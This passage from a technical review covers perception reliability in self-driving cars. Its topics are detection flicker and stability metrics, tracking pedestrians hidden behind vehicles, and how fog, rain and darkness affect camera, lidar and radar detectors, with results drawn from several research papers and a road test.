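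Flicker also delays the start of a track. The lane software requires three consecutive matches to start one, which takes 0.3 seconds with a perfect detector. A detector that misses the object in 30 per cent of frames takes 0.64 seconds on average, because each miss restarts the count. At 20 metres per second, the car travels nearly 13 metres in that time instead of 6.

One remedy is to use a lower confidence threshold for objects that already have a track. For the cyclist with an average score of 0.52, lowering the threshold to 0.4 once the track exists cuts the miss rate from 34 per cent to under 1 per cent. According to Uchida and colleagues, the tracker ByteTrack finds more objects by using low-confidence detections in a second round of matching. The lower threshold also makes the system more likely to continue a track on a bush or a shadow after the cyclist has left.

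Taherin and colleagues tested the other remedy, continuing to report an object that the detector has just missed. Their software did this for at most two consecutive detector frames, and only if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. Average precision was 0.617, up from 0.577 when the software deleted objects at the first miss. When they allowed five or eight frames, accuracy fell because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

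### Measuring stability

Researchers have devised separate scores for stability. *PTC-IoU* (2026) describes one that needs no marked boxes and could therefore run in a car on the road. It compares the total confidence of all detections in two adjacent frames, S₁ and S₂, with the confidence they share, C. Each object that the software matches between the frames contributes the lower of its two scores to C. The result is

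C / (S₁ + S₂ − C)

Suppose two cars stay in view for two frames. The detector gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.8 in the first frame, but finds only the first car in the second frame, with a score of 0.7. Then S₁ is 1.7, S₂ and C are both 0.7, and the result is 0.41. Perfect persistence would give 1. The result also falls when a car actually leaves the view.

Wang and colleagues' Stability Index uses recordings with marked boxes, so it can separate errors from real movement. It compares a detector's output for the same object at two moments half a second apart:

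SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h)/3

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- SI_c is the stability of the confidence score. It is 1 minus the change in confidence, divided by the range between the detector's 1st and 99th percentile scores. This division stops a detector from looking stable just because all its scores lie close together.
- SI_l is the stability of the box's location. The calculation first expresses each predicted position relative to the object's true position and heading, which removes real movement. It then gives the two boxes the same size and heading and divides the volume they share by the total volume they cover.
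- SI_e does the same for the box's extent, meaning its length, width and height, with position and heading held equal.
- SI_h does the same for the heading, and is 0 if the heading error changes by 45 degrees or more.

Suppose a detector places a 4.5-metre car correctly in the first frame and half a metre too far forward in the second. The two boxes share 4 metres of a combined 5, so SI_l is 0.8. If size and heading stay the same, the average in brackets is 0.93. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the detector's confidence scores usually span a range of 0.8, SI_c is 0.625 and the final index is 0.58.

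The index is 0 if the detector misses the object in either frame. A constant error does not lower the index, so a detector that always places the car ahead half a metre too far forward can score a perfect 1. The index also misses some flicker, because a detection could vanish and return in the half second between the two frames.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on Waymo's dataset. The table gives four of their vehicle results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The accuracy score is average precision, adjusted for heading errors.

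| Detector | Sensors | Accuracy | Stability Index | Confidence | Location | Extent | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Lidar | 72.60 | 81.37 | 90.2 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 73.73 | 80.52 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| DSVT | Lidar | 78.82 | 84.90 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| TransFusion | Lidar and cameras | 79.00 | 82.32 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 95.7 |

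The more accurate lidar detectors were usually more stable too. The correlation between accuracy and stability scores for vehicles is about 0.83 across all eleven detectors and about 0.96 among the ten that use only lidar, so Wang and colleagues went too far in concluding that the two have no evident correlation. Still, accuracy alone doesn't guarantee stability. TransFusion was the most accurate of the eleven but clearly less stable than DSVT, and CenterPoint was the least stable although three detectors were less accurate.

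They suggest that camera images made TransFusion less certain because images give only indirect evidence of distance. The index's separate scores only partly support this explanation. TransFusion's locations were about as stable as DSVT's, its sizes and headings were more stable, and it scored worse only on confidence.

Ten of the eleven detectors use no cameras, and the other does not rely on cameras alone. Flicker is therefore a general problem of neural-network detectors, including those that measure distance directly with lidar.

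### Training a detector to be consistent

Giving a detector several frames at once helps a little. With four lidar scans instead of one, CenterPoint's Stability Index for vehicles rose from 80.52 to 81.74. Wang and colleagues got a much larger gain with a training method called Prediction Consistency Learning. It gives the network two frames of the same scene, randomly flipped, rotated and rescaled. It then reverses these changes in the output, calculates the errors for each object and penalises any difference between the errors in the two frames. This trains the detector to keep its errors consistent from frame to frame.

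Five rounds of this extra training raised CenterPoint's index to 86.00, above all eleven detectors in the main comparison, and added no computation during driving. The same amount of extra training without the penalty raised it only to 80.93. Penalising only inconsistent confidence raised it to 84.04, so most of the gain came from steadier confidence scores.

In the version with the highest index, the stability of pedestrian detections rose from 68.40 to 73.14, but their accuracy fell from 69.50 to 67.82. Pedestrian detections were much less stable than vehicle detections to begin with.

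### Camera-only results

The best camera-only comparison covers road markings and edges rather than vehicles. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 networks and variants that map the surrounding road while driving, most of them using only cameras. Its stability score also combines confidence with location and shape. An element such as a lane divider gets full marks for presence if its confidence stays above or below the threshold in both frames, and half marks if it crosses the threshold. The average presence score can be used to calculate how often elements crossed.

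| Network | Sensors | Accuracy (mAP × 100) | Stability | Elements crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Cameras | 44.1 | 71.6 | 18% |
| MapTR | Cameras and lidar | 62.8 | 74.0 | 17% |
| GeMap | Cameras | 62.7 | 74.7 | 18% |
| GeMap | Cameras and lidar | 66.5 | 71.8 | 22% |
| HRMapNet | Cameras | 67.2 | 75.9 | 15% |
| StreamMapNet | Cameras | 63.3 | 91.9 | 7% |

Adding lidar made both MapTR and GeMap more accurate, but it made MapTR more stable and GeMap less stable. The most stable network in the table, StreamMapNet, uses only cameras and carries information forward from earlier frames. Without that memory, its stability was 83.8. But memory doesn't always improve stability. Adding it to the version of MapTR in the table reduced stability from 71.6 to 66.6. Shan and colleagues found that memory worked best in networks designed around it.

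These results may not carry over to pedestrians and cars, which move and hide one another. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) includes a small comparison of two image networks on pedestrians in clear daylight. It scored each detection by multiplying the accuracy of the pedestrian's outline by the network's confidence. ConvNeXt-V2 had the higher average precision, but its scores fluctuated more than Mask2Former's within 50 metres.

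*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines flicker in camera-based occupancy maps, which divide the space around the car into small blocks and label each one as empty or as part of a pedestrian, a vehicle, the road and so on. In one scene, a pedestrian walks along the pavement behind roadside plants. SurroundOcc, a network that processes each moment separately, missed the pedestrian in the seventh and ninth frames but not in the eighth. The frames are about half a second apart, so the pedestrian disappeared twice within about a second. A second network, which also used earlier frames, missed the pedestrian in the eighth frame.

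OccLinker is a small add-on meant to reduce flicker. It compares the current image features with those from earlier frames and with the differences between the intervening images, then adds a correction to the original network's output. Consistency is the share of blocks that keep the same label from one frame to the next, measured separately for moving and static objects. With OccLinker added, SurroundOcc's consistency rose from 58.33 to 60.64 for moving objects and from 91.71 to 92.54 for static ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its overlap with the true occupied space rose from 31.49 to 33.12 per cent.

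Those numbers may overstate the improvement for moving objects. A block's label should change when a car drives out of it, so even a perfect map would score below 100. Accuracy for types of object that can move also fell from 18.39 to 18.26, even though the labels became more consistent. Tesla's network takes in many seconds of video, so it should have fewer isolated misses than SurroundOcc, but MapTR's result shows that memory alone doesn't guarantee this.

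### False speeds and changing plans

A missed detection can corrupt the tracker's estimate of an object's speed as well as its position. The longer a tracker goes without a match, the less certain its prediction becomes and the wider it has to search. Suppose two cars are parked 6 metres apart. If the detector loses the first and, half a second later, finds only the second, the tracker may treat them as one car moving at 12 metres per second. Wang and colleagues show a real example in which flickering boxes led to a wrong match and an abnormal speed. In another of their examples, a stationary vehicle's box shook, and the software predicted that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

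Networks that process several frames can estimate speed directly instead of relying entirely on a tracker. *BEVFormer* (2022) noted that earlier camera-based detectors could barely estimate speed, and reduced the average error to 0.378 metres per second on nuScenes. *PETRv2* (2022) reported that adding previous frames to an existing network cut the average speed error from 0.808 to 0.343 metres per second.

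Unstable detection of road markings affects the car's own path. Uchida and colleagues report that losing the current lane caused abrupt stops, and that sideways errors in the lane's position made the steering oscillate. With their tracking rules, connections between lanes switched on and off 63.3 per cent less often, and the labels of lane boundaries changed 30.2 per cent less often. The figures come from 16 of their company's own recordings, so outsiders can't compare the results with those of other systems.

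Plans can flicker even when detections are steady. Many end-to-end networks generate several possible paths, score them and choose the best. If passing a parked van and waiting behind it have almost equal scores, a slight change in the image can reverse the choice, and the car may start to pull out and then brake.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents MomAD, a camera-based system designed to prevent this. MomAD measures the distance between each new candidate path and the previous plan at the point on either path that lies farthest from the other. It selects the candidate with the smallest distance, combines it with information from the previous step, and generates a new set of paths to choose from. The car can still change plans, but the previous plan influences the new one.

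Song and colleagues tested MomAD against a similar system, SparseDrive, on 17 turning scenes from nuScenes. MomAD's successive six-second plans differed by about 1.9 metres, compared with 2.9 for SparseDrive, and its collision rate was 26 per cent lower. Because the scenes were recorded, a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped another road user's recorded position. With only 680 samples, the collision figure is probably based on few collisions. In a driving simulator, which is more realistic because each plan affects what happens next, MomAD improved the success rate by up to 16.3 per cent.

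### The delay from smoothing

Every method that waits for more evidence reacts later to a real change. A basic smoothing filter shows the trade-off:

new estimate = α × latest measurement + (1 − α) × previous estimate

With α = 0.2, the filter cuts independent random errors to a third of their size. But if the measured quantity changes at a steady rate, the estimate trails it by four frames, or 0.4 seconds at 10 frames per second. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the filter overestimates its speed by 2.4 metres per second. A tracker that also estimates acceleration can reduce this lag, although Taherin and colleagues warn that their filter, which does this, can still misplace a pedestrian who suddenly steps sideways.

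Yu and colleagues tried this kind of smoothing on SurroundOcc's maps. With α = 0.45, consistency for moving objects rose from 58.06 to 67.22, but average accuracy across the classes fell from 20.26 to 17.67. With α = 0.15, consistency reached 89.16 and accuracy fell to 11.84. The map was steady largely because it hardly responded to new images. Much of the loss in accuracy came from ignoring the car's own movement, which left old labels in the wrong places. A filter that corrected for this movement kept accuracy at 20.13 and still raised consistency to 61.66, slightly more than OccLinker did. That is a good result for such a simple method, though OccLinker also improved accuracy.

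Detections go out of date quickly. When Taherin and colleagues ran their detector on only every second frame and reused the previous boxes in between, average precision fell from 0.609 to 0.523, even though the reused boxes were only a fifth of a second old.

The same trade-off applies to software that checks whether a tracker has failed. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) found that averaging over more frames smoothed out brief fluctuations but delayed the warning when a tracker really had lost its object.

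A system could instead try to recognise the detector's misses as they happen and slow down. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that uses the internal signals of the CenterPoint detector, again with lidar alone. In 15 per cent of nuScenes frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Using four frames instead of one only improved the monitor's ability to tell frames with a miss from frames without one from 0.686 to 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised a false alarm in 76 per cent of the frames without one, so a car that slowed at every alarm would slow down most of the time.

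## Keeping track of objects that are out of sight

A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second behind a parked van 5 metres long is out of sight for about 3.6 seconds. A tracker that runs at 10 frames per second and deletes a track after five missed detections drops the pedestrian after half a second. A car approaching at 50 km/h then covers 43 metres before the pedestrian reappears.

Lidar would not prevent this, because the van blocks laser light just as it blocks visible light. Some of the clearest evidence of the problem comes from lidar trackers. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the CenterPoint tracker on Waymo's lidar recordings and counted identity switches, in which a vehicle that already had a track received a new one. Of the 2,891 switches among vehicles, 2,890 happened because the software had deleted the first track too early.

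### Deciding when an object has gone

Most 3D trackers end a track after a fixed number of missed frames, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). Wang and colleagues put the usual limit at fewer than five. Their tracker never deletes a track. It moves each unmatched track along at its last estimated speed and resumes it if a detection later appears near the predicted position. This cut identity switches from 2,891 to 114.

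But the share of vehicles missed hardly changed, at about 33 per cent. The software outputs a track only when it has a detection in the current frame, so that its predictions can't count as false detections. It can recognise the pedestrian when they emerge on the far side of the van, but until then a planner that relies on its output gets no information about them.

To report hidden objects as well, a tracker has to judge whether a miss means that the object has gone. Let r be the probability that the object is there, and P_D the probability that the detector would find it if it were. By Bayes' rule, each miss multiplies the odds that the object is there by 1 − P_D:

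new odds = (1 − P_D) × r/(1 − r)

If the tracker is 95 per cent sure that the pedestrian is there, the odds are 19 to 1. In plain view, with a detection probability P_D of 0.9, each miss cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value, and three misses leave a probability of 2 per cent. Behind the van, with P_D at 0.05, the probability is still 75 per cent after 36 misses in a row.

The tracker also has to estimate P_D, the probability of detecting an object, which depends on whether something blocks the view. Earlier methods used only the single best estimate of every other object's position. In *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) instead average over the possible positions and allow for the chance that the blocking object isn't there. Suppose P_D is 0.05 if the van blocks the view and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the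 tracker estimates a 70 per cent chance that the van blocks the view, P_D becomes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.3. Their method outperformed comparable ones in a test on video.

A wrong prediction of the object's position can still make this calculation fail. Suppose the pedestrian stops behind the van. A tracker that assumes a constant speed predicts that the pedestrian will be in full view after 3.6 seconds. It detects nobody there, and three more misses nearly erase the pedestrian's record, even though the pedestrian is still behind the van. To avoid this, the tracker has to keep several possible positions, including some behind the van.

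Vehicles that turn while hidden cause the same difficulty. *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) shows a car that disappears during a turn. Conventional trackers often fail in this situation, but the paper's method keeps the car's track by using its position relative to the roadside.

### Why trained networks drop hidden objects

A neural network that receives many frames could in principle learn to keep track of hidden objects from examples, but the usual training data lead it to drop them. Each marked box in the nuScenes dataset comes with a count of the lidar and radar points inside it. MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training 3D detectors, generally treats a box as valid only if it contains at least one point, and its nuScenes code removes the other boxes before training. When a pedestrian walks behind a van and no points fall inside the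 box, the label disappears, so the network learns to stop reporting the pedestrian. A camera-only network trained on these labels learns the same behavior, even though it never receives lidar data on the road.

The scoring rules add to the problem. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BeyondSight* that the standard nuScenes evaluation counts a prediction for a hidden object as a false detection. A detector that correctly keeps track of a hidden pedestrian therefore gets a lower score.

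Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, made up for the missing labels by training on simulated street videos, since a simulator can supply the position of every hidden person. Their network, PermaTrack, had a memory that it updated with each frame. Training it to report every hidden object brought no benefit, partly because some of those objects had never been visible, so the video gave no earlier view from which to locate them. Accuracy on the simulated videos rose from 62.2 to 65.9 out of 100 when the training included a hidden object only if it had already been visible for two frames.

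The score rose again, to 67.0, when the network was trained on hidden positions calculated from a constant velocity instead of the true ones. In one example, a woman walks behind a bus stop and stands still. The network could not have predicted from the earlier frames that she would stop, so the true label only added noise. PermaTrack also did well on real video. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, it scored 48.6 out of 100 for tracking people, compared with 40.4 for the earlier CenterTrack. But PermaTrack too left hidden objects out of its output, because they would have been penalized as false detections.

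At *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's vision team, described a memory for the company's camera-only cars. The system stored image features every 27 milliseconds, so the network could use features from before another car blocked the view. It also stored features each time the car had travelled a fixed distance, because a car waiting at a red light could otherwise lose the lane markings it had passed. Another module kept a grid of the surroundings and could leave part of it unchanged while a vehicle blocked the view of that part.

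Karpathy showed a clip in which a passing car briefly hid two others. Networks that processed single frames lost track of the two cars, but the video network did not. One clip isn't enough to establish how often this works or how long the network can keep track of a hidden object. Tesla's system probably has a longer memory now, as Elluswamy's example of 30 seconds of video suggests, and 30 seconds is several times longer than the walk behind the van. But a network may have access to earlier frames without having learned to use them to track hidden objects.

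### How BeyondSight keeps a record

Papais and colleagues tested this directly by changing both the labels and the network. They start from a definition. Let o_i(t) be 1 if object i is observable at time t and 0 if it isn't, and let R(t) be the set of records that the system holds at that time. The system has object permanence if, for every object and every moment:

o_i(t) = 0 and o_i(t′) = 1 for some t′ < t ⇒ R(t) contains a record of i

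The rule requires the system to keep a record of any object that it could observe earlier and can't observe now. The system can never drop a record, but the recorded position doesn't have to be correct. The rule also doesn't cover objects that the system could never observe, such as a child who was already behind a van when the car arrived.

BeyondSight is a camera-based end-to-end network built on SparseDrive, the system that Song and colleagues compared with MomAD. It represents each possible object as a list of numbers called a query, and updates the queries in three steps:

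1. The network carries the queries forward from the previous frame, using their predicted motion and their relations to one another. This step has no access to the new images, so an empty-looking patch of pavement can't erase a record.
2. It adds new queries for objects that may have just appeared, and updates the whole set from the new images. Training for this step uses only observable objects, so the network doesn't have to invent a pedestrian from a picture of a van.
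3. It compares the carried-forward version of each object with the updated one, keeps the version with the higher confidence and refines it. It also estimates whether the object is currently observable.

For the pedestrian behind the van, the frames are half a second apart, so the first step moves the record 0.7 metres along the pavement. The second step finds only the side of the van there, so it should give a low confidence. The third step can then keep the carried-forward record and pass it to the prediction and planning modules. The additions slow the network from 6.1 to 6.0 frames per second on a desktop graphics card.

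Papais and colleagues then extended the labels of nuScenes from 932,000 boxes to 1.33 million. About 266,000 of the added boxes were already in the dataset, but training code normally discards them because they contain no lidar or radar points. Software filled in another 11,000 for objects that vanished and came back, and extrapolated 119,000 for objects that didn't return before the recording ended. To check the method, the researchers hid stretches of known movement and reconstructed them, with an average error of 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds.

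They count about 30 per cent of the road users and other objects in nuScenes as unobservable at any one time, meaning that neither lidar nor radar receives a return from them. Some of these objects are simply far away, and a camera might still see a few of them.

The table shows the accuracy (mAP) on unobservable objects as the researchers added each part.

| Network | Standard labels | Labels that include hidden objects |
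|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0 | 0.021 |
| With records carried forward | 0 | 0.126 |
| With merging as well | 0 | 0.194 |
| With extra training on hidden objects | – | 0.213 |
| Full BeyondSight | – | 0.249 |

With the standard labels, even a network that carried records forward scored zero. Changing the labels alone raised the score only to 0.021. The network needed both a way to carry records forward and training examples that rewarded doing so. Accuracy on observable objects also rose slightly, from 0.415 for the original SparseDrive to 0.421.

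The score of 0.249 comes from a more lenient test than usual. Because nobody can be sure where a hidden object was, the test allows a larger position error the longer the object has been hidden. For a pedestrian who was walking at a steady 1.4 metres per second and has been hidden for 3.6 seconds, it allows an extra 1.7 metres.

Better records brought the planned path closer to the one the human driver took, reducing the average distance between them from 0.61 to 0.54 metres across the standard test. The researchers also picked out 600 samples in which a hidden road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path in the next four seconds. In these samples, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 per cent, but this represents only a handful of collisions, so chance could explain the difference.

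Like the nuScenes test of MomAD, these tests scored the plans against recorded drives. If the human driver didn't slow down for a hidden pedestrian, a plan that slowed down would count as less accurate. A stronger test would let the system drive in a simulator where pedestrians step out from behind vans.

### Learning from reappearances

Labels for hidden objects are expensive, and software has to estimate some of them. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) tried to do without labels altogether. Their method learns from the moment when an object reappears, which shows where it must have gone. The network in an earlier paper, *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (2020), also learned from frames in which the target was visible, but it still needed labels for those frames.

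iSEE belongs to a family of networks that divide a video among a fixed number of "slots", each of which comes to represent one object. Normally, every slot takes in new image information at every frame. When a cyclist passes in front of a car, the car's slot may therefore start to represent the cyclist.

iSEE compares how strongly a slot responds to the current image with its strongest response so far. If the response near the object's last position falls below half, iSEE freezes the slot's description of the object's appearance. It unfreezes the description once the response anywhere in the image climbs above 90 per cent. Meanwhile, a separate component keeps updating the object's estimated position, and its training target is the place where the object reappears.

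For the driving test, Paudel and colleagues used KITTI videos, in which they found 39 occasions when a car disappeared for 0.1 to 2.2 seconds. iSEE returned the car to its original slot in 48.4 per cent of the scored cases, compared with 29.0 per cent for SlotContrast, the network it builds on, and 87.1 per cent for RAM, a tracker trained with labels. These percentages match 15, 9 and 27 cases out of 31, so the sample is small. The test checks only whether the system recognises the car when it reappears, not whether it tracked the car's position in the meantime.

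iSEE can fail by reassigning a hidden car's slot to another car that looks similar. A planner might then mistake the second car for the first and lose its record of the one that is still hidden. In simulated scenes, iSEE sometimes reassigned a slot to another object before the first had reappeared. It also sometimes changed the estimated position of an object that was standing still.

Camera movement made the task much harder. In simulated scenes with a fixed camera, iSEE scored 80.5 out of 100 at locating objects hidden behind others, while a baseline that left its estimate at the last visible position scored 57.8. With a moving camera, iSEE scored 54.4 and the baseline 51.4. A car's cameras are nearly always moving when the position of a hidden pedestrian matters, so most of iSEE's advantage may disappear on the road.

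### Records of objects that have gone or turned

A system that tracks hidden objects for longer will also keep more objects that are no longer there. Papais and colleagues measured both this error and the benefit of longer tracking. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Time out of sight | Hidden objects still on record | Hidden-object records that match nothing | False records per correct one |
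|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% | about 6 |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% | about 8 |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% | about 50 |

The pedestrian behind the van falls in the middle row, so BeyondSight would keep the record about half the time. A planner that braked for every hidden object on record would almost always brake for something that isn't there. BeyondSight's standard mAP rose from 0.415 to 0.427 under rules that count false records as errors, so most of them probably have low confidence scores. The planner could ignore records below some confidence threshold, but it would then miss some real pedestrians too.

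The right response to an uncertain record also depends on what the car can do. Slowing gently for a pedestrian who may not exist is much less risky than braking hard. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 from 30 km/h. A fairly weak suspicion that someone is behind the van can justify slowing to 30, even if it wouldn't justify an emergency stop.

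A record can also be wrong about someone who is still there. The van is about 2 metres wide, so a pedestrian who turns towards the road as soon as the van hides them could step out from behind it after roughly a second and a half. A system that assumes steady walking would expect them at the far end of the van two seconds after that. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that their added labels assume fairly smooth movement and may miss sudden stops and turns. A network trained on those labels therefore gets few examples of the movement most likely to put a hidden pedestrian in front of the car. Papais and colleagues suggest simulated training scenes, where the hidden positions are known exactly, and memory that represents its own uncertainty.

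Lidar could improve the car's record of the pedestrian by measuring their position more accurately before the van hides them. A speed error of 0.343 metres per second, PETRv2's average with cameras, grows into a position error of 1.2 metres over 3.6 seconds. But if the pedestrian stops as soon as they are out of sight, the prediction will be 5 metres off even if the starting speed was exactly right. Cars with lidar therefore need memory and suitable training labels as much as camera-only cars do. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with several kinds of sensor failed to account for a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

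When an object is hidden from a car's sensors, a sensor with a different viewpoint can help more than another type of sensor on the car. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) describes a network of cameras that share their tracks. When one camera loses its view of a person, its estimate of their position can drift, but another camera with a clear view can keep correcting it. The first camera can also start a track for someone who has never been in its view. To get the same benefit, a car would need a feed from a roadside camera or another vehicle.

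## Tests in glare, fog, rain and darkness

Bad weather and poor light usually make a pedestrian fainter or more blurred in the image, rather than hiding them completely as a parked van would. The detector's confidence therefore falls towards its threshold, and flicker, lost tracks and range errors all become more likely.

### What happens to the image

Low sun or an oncoming headlight can saturate pixels in a camera sensor, so that extra light no longer changes their readings. A white lorry and the bright sky behind it can then have the same value, which erases the edge between them. A shorter exposure brings the sky back within range but makes a pedestrian in the shade even darker. Some light also scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over parts of the image well away from the sun.

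In fog, the droplets weaken the light from an object and add scattered light of their own. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, calculates the brightness I of each pixel with a standard formula:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

In fog, a pixel's recorded brightness is Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd), where J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is larger the denser the fog. The difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the background just behind them is therefore multiplied by t. When visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A coat that differs from its background by 100 brightness levels in clear air differs by 22 levels at 50 metres in this fog, and by only 5 at 100 metres.

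Images taken in the dark are noisy because each pixel collects few photons. Photons arrive at random moments, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N between frames. That variation is 1 per cent at 10,000 photons, which hardly matters, but 10 per cent at 100, which is enough to hide dark clothes against a dark road. Headlights help most at short range, since someone 60 metres away receives a quarter of the light that reaches someone at 30. A longer exposure collects more photons but causes motion blur. With the 2,000-pixel lens from the earlier examples, a pedestrian crossing the road 20 metres ahead blurs across about four pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure.

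Rain leaves streaks in the image and drops on the glass. A drop in front of the lens bends light and distorts part of the image, and a wet road reflects lamps so that they appear twice. Mud blocks the same part of every frame until it comes off.

### Lidar and radar in the same conditions

Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, but bad weather affects it. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists weaker echoes, false echoes and thinner point clouds among the effects of fog, rain and snow. Echoes fade quickly because the pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, which squares the factor t. For the same fog as before, the formula gives these figures:

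| Distance | Contrast left in the camera image | Laser light left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The two columns don't show which sensor fails first, because a lidar may still detect an echo that is much weaker than in clear air.

Droplets near the car also reflect some of the pulse back, and software can mistake this backscatter for an obstacle. Full-waveform lidar can partly solve this by recording how the returning light rises and falls over time. Light from fog 10 metres away arrives well before the echo from a car at 50 metres, so the receiver may pick up a weak late peak after a strong early one. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides a dataset for training detectors to use this technique.

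Radar gets through fog because its wavelength is much longer than the width of the droplets. According to *FogDrive*, a 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre, too small to scatter the waves much. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain has a somewhat larger effect. Radar's coarse detail is a problem in any weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) presents a detector that uses radar alone, and its hardest task was distinguishing saloon cars from buses and lorries, because they all reflect radio waves in a similar way.

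### Benchmarks with artificial weather

Researchers often use software to add effects such as fog to clear recordings. They can then measure how much worse a detector performs by comparing its results on the same scene with and without the fog.

*RoboBEV* (2023) created a dataset called nuScenes-C by degrading the nuScenes images in eight ways: excess brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, coarser colours, missing cameras and missing frames. One version of the detector BEVerse kept only about 12 per cent of its normal performance in artificial darkness. DETR3D, which did worse than BEVerse on clear images, was the most robust detector in the dark. In snow and darkness, large errors in estimated depth tended to go with steep drops in performance, which suggests that misjudged distance accounted for part of the loss.

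*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extended the test to 30 models. Detectors that scored higher on clear images generally scored higher on damaged ones too. But the share of performance they kept varied widely, even among detectors that were equally good in clear conditions, so a good score in clear weather doesn't guarantee a good one in the dark. The researchers suspected that some designs fit the nuScenes images too closely. The 12 per cent figure is several years old and comes from one research model, so it is a poor guide to any current car.

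RoboBEV covered only cameras. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) artificially corrupted lidar and camera data together, including with bad weather at several severity levels. Newer datasets, such as *FogDrive*, model the physics more carefully. *FogDrive* uses the true depth of every pixel in a driving simulator, so distant cars fade more than near ones, and it has three calibrated fog densities for cameras. Its lidar data include backscatter near the sensor, and dense fog greatly shortens the lidar's usable range.

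*FogDrive* leaves the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that fog has a negligible effect on radar. The physics supports this, but a test on *FogDrive* therefore assumes radar's advantage in fog instead of measuring it. Other simulated results need similar caution. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested networks that combine data from several vehicles on Adver-City-R, a simulated dataset not used in their training. A network with lidar and cameras was the best of its family in clear weather and rain, but its average precision fell to 33 out of 100 in fog because of backscatter. A version with radar and cameras reached about 65 in some of the foggy scenes.

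### Artificial fog and real weather

Simulated fog may differ from natural fog in ways that affect detectors. Natural fog is often patchy, while a simple simulation uses one density for the whole scene. At night, the car's headlights light up the droplets closest to the camera, an effect that *FogDrive*'s formula leaves out. Fog machines produce real droplets, but these may differ in size from those on a foggy motorway. *Fog-FWL* contains 7,527 lidar frames from real scenes and 12,000 simulated frames with uneven fog. The real scenes contain only artificial fog, which the paper describes as a limitation.

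Running the same detector in artificial and natural fog of equal measured density would directly test whether results from artificial fog apply to natural fog. Without that test, artificial fog is better evidence of which detector works best in fog than of the visibility at which a particular car will miss a pedestrian.

Recordings of natural weather avoid this problem, but no two drives are the same. The Seeing Through Fog dataset of 2020 was an early large collection recorded on winter roads in northern Europe, and later projects have added modern radar. *RADE-Net* compares detectors by weather type. Detectors that used lidar, alone or with cameras, were the most accurate in normal weather but lost a lot of accuracy in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The radar-only detector beat them in almost every category of bad weather. Radar detectors also did notably better in bad weather than in normal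 weather. Fog can't improve a radar's view, so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier in some other way, perhaps with fewer or closer vehicles. That difference could also distort the comparison between sensors.

*RAF* (2026) reports results more favourable to lidar. In adverse weather, a detector using cameras and radar scored 41.5 for average precision on the overhead map, and adding lidar raised the score to 66.4. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded the radar's height data to suit the older detector's design. Lidar can evidently still be useful in bad weather even when it loses much of its accuracy.

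The same work also added cameras to detectors that already had lidar and radar. The cameras always helped in normal weather, but in bad weather they sometimes lowered the score because water or snow blocking the view acted as noise. A fusion system can learn to give less weight to a blocked camera, but a camera-only system has no other type of sensor to rely on.

### The Dongchedi tests

Tests of whole cars also cover what dataset tests leave out, such as planning, braking and tyres. In July 2025, the Chinese media outlet Dongchedi closed a highway and ran 36 cars with driver assistance through six dangerous scenarios. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), two of these took place at night, one with a lorry jutting out from the hard shoulder beside roadworks and the other with an unlit car standing across two lanes. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five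 of the six scenarios, the best result. The Model X drove into a construction zone, and the Model 3 braked too late for a dummy boar.

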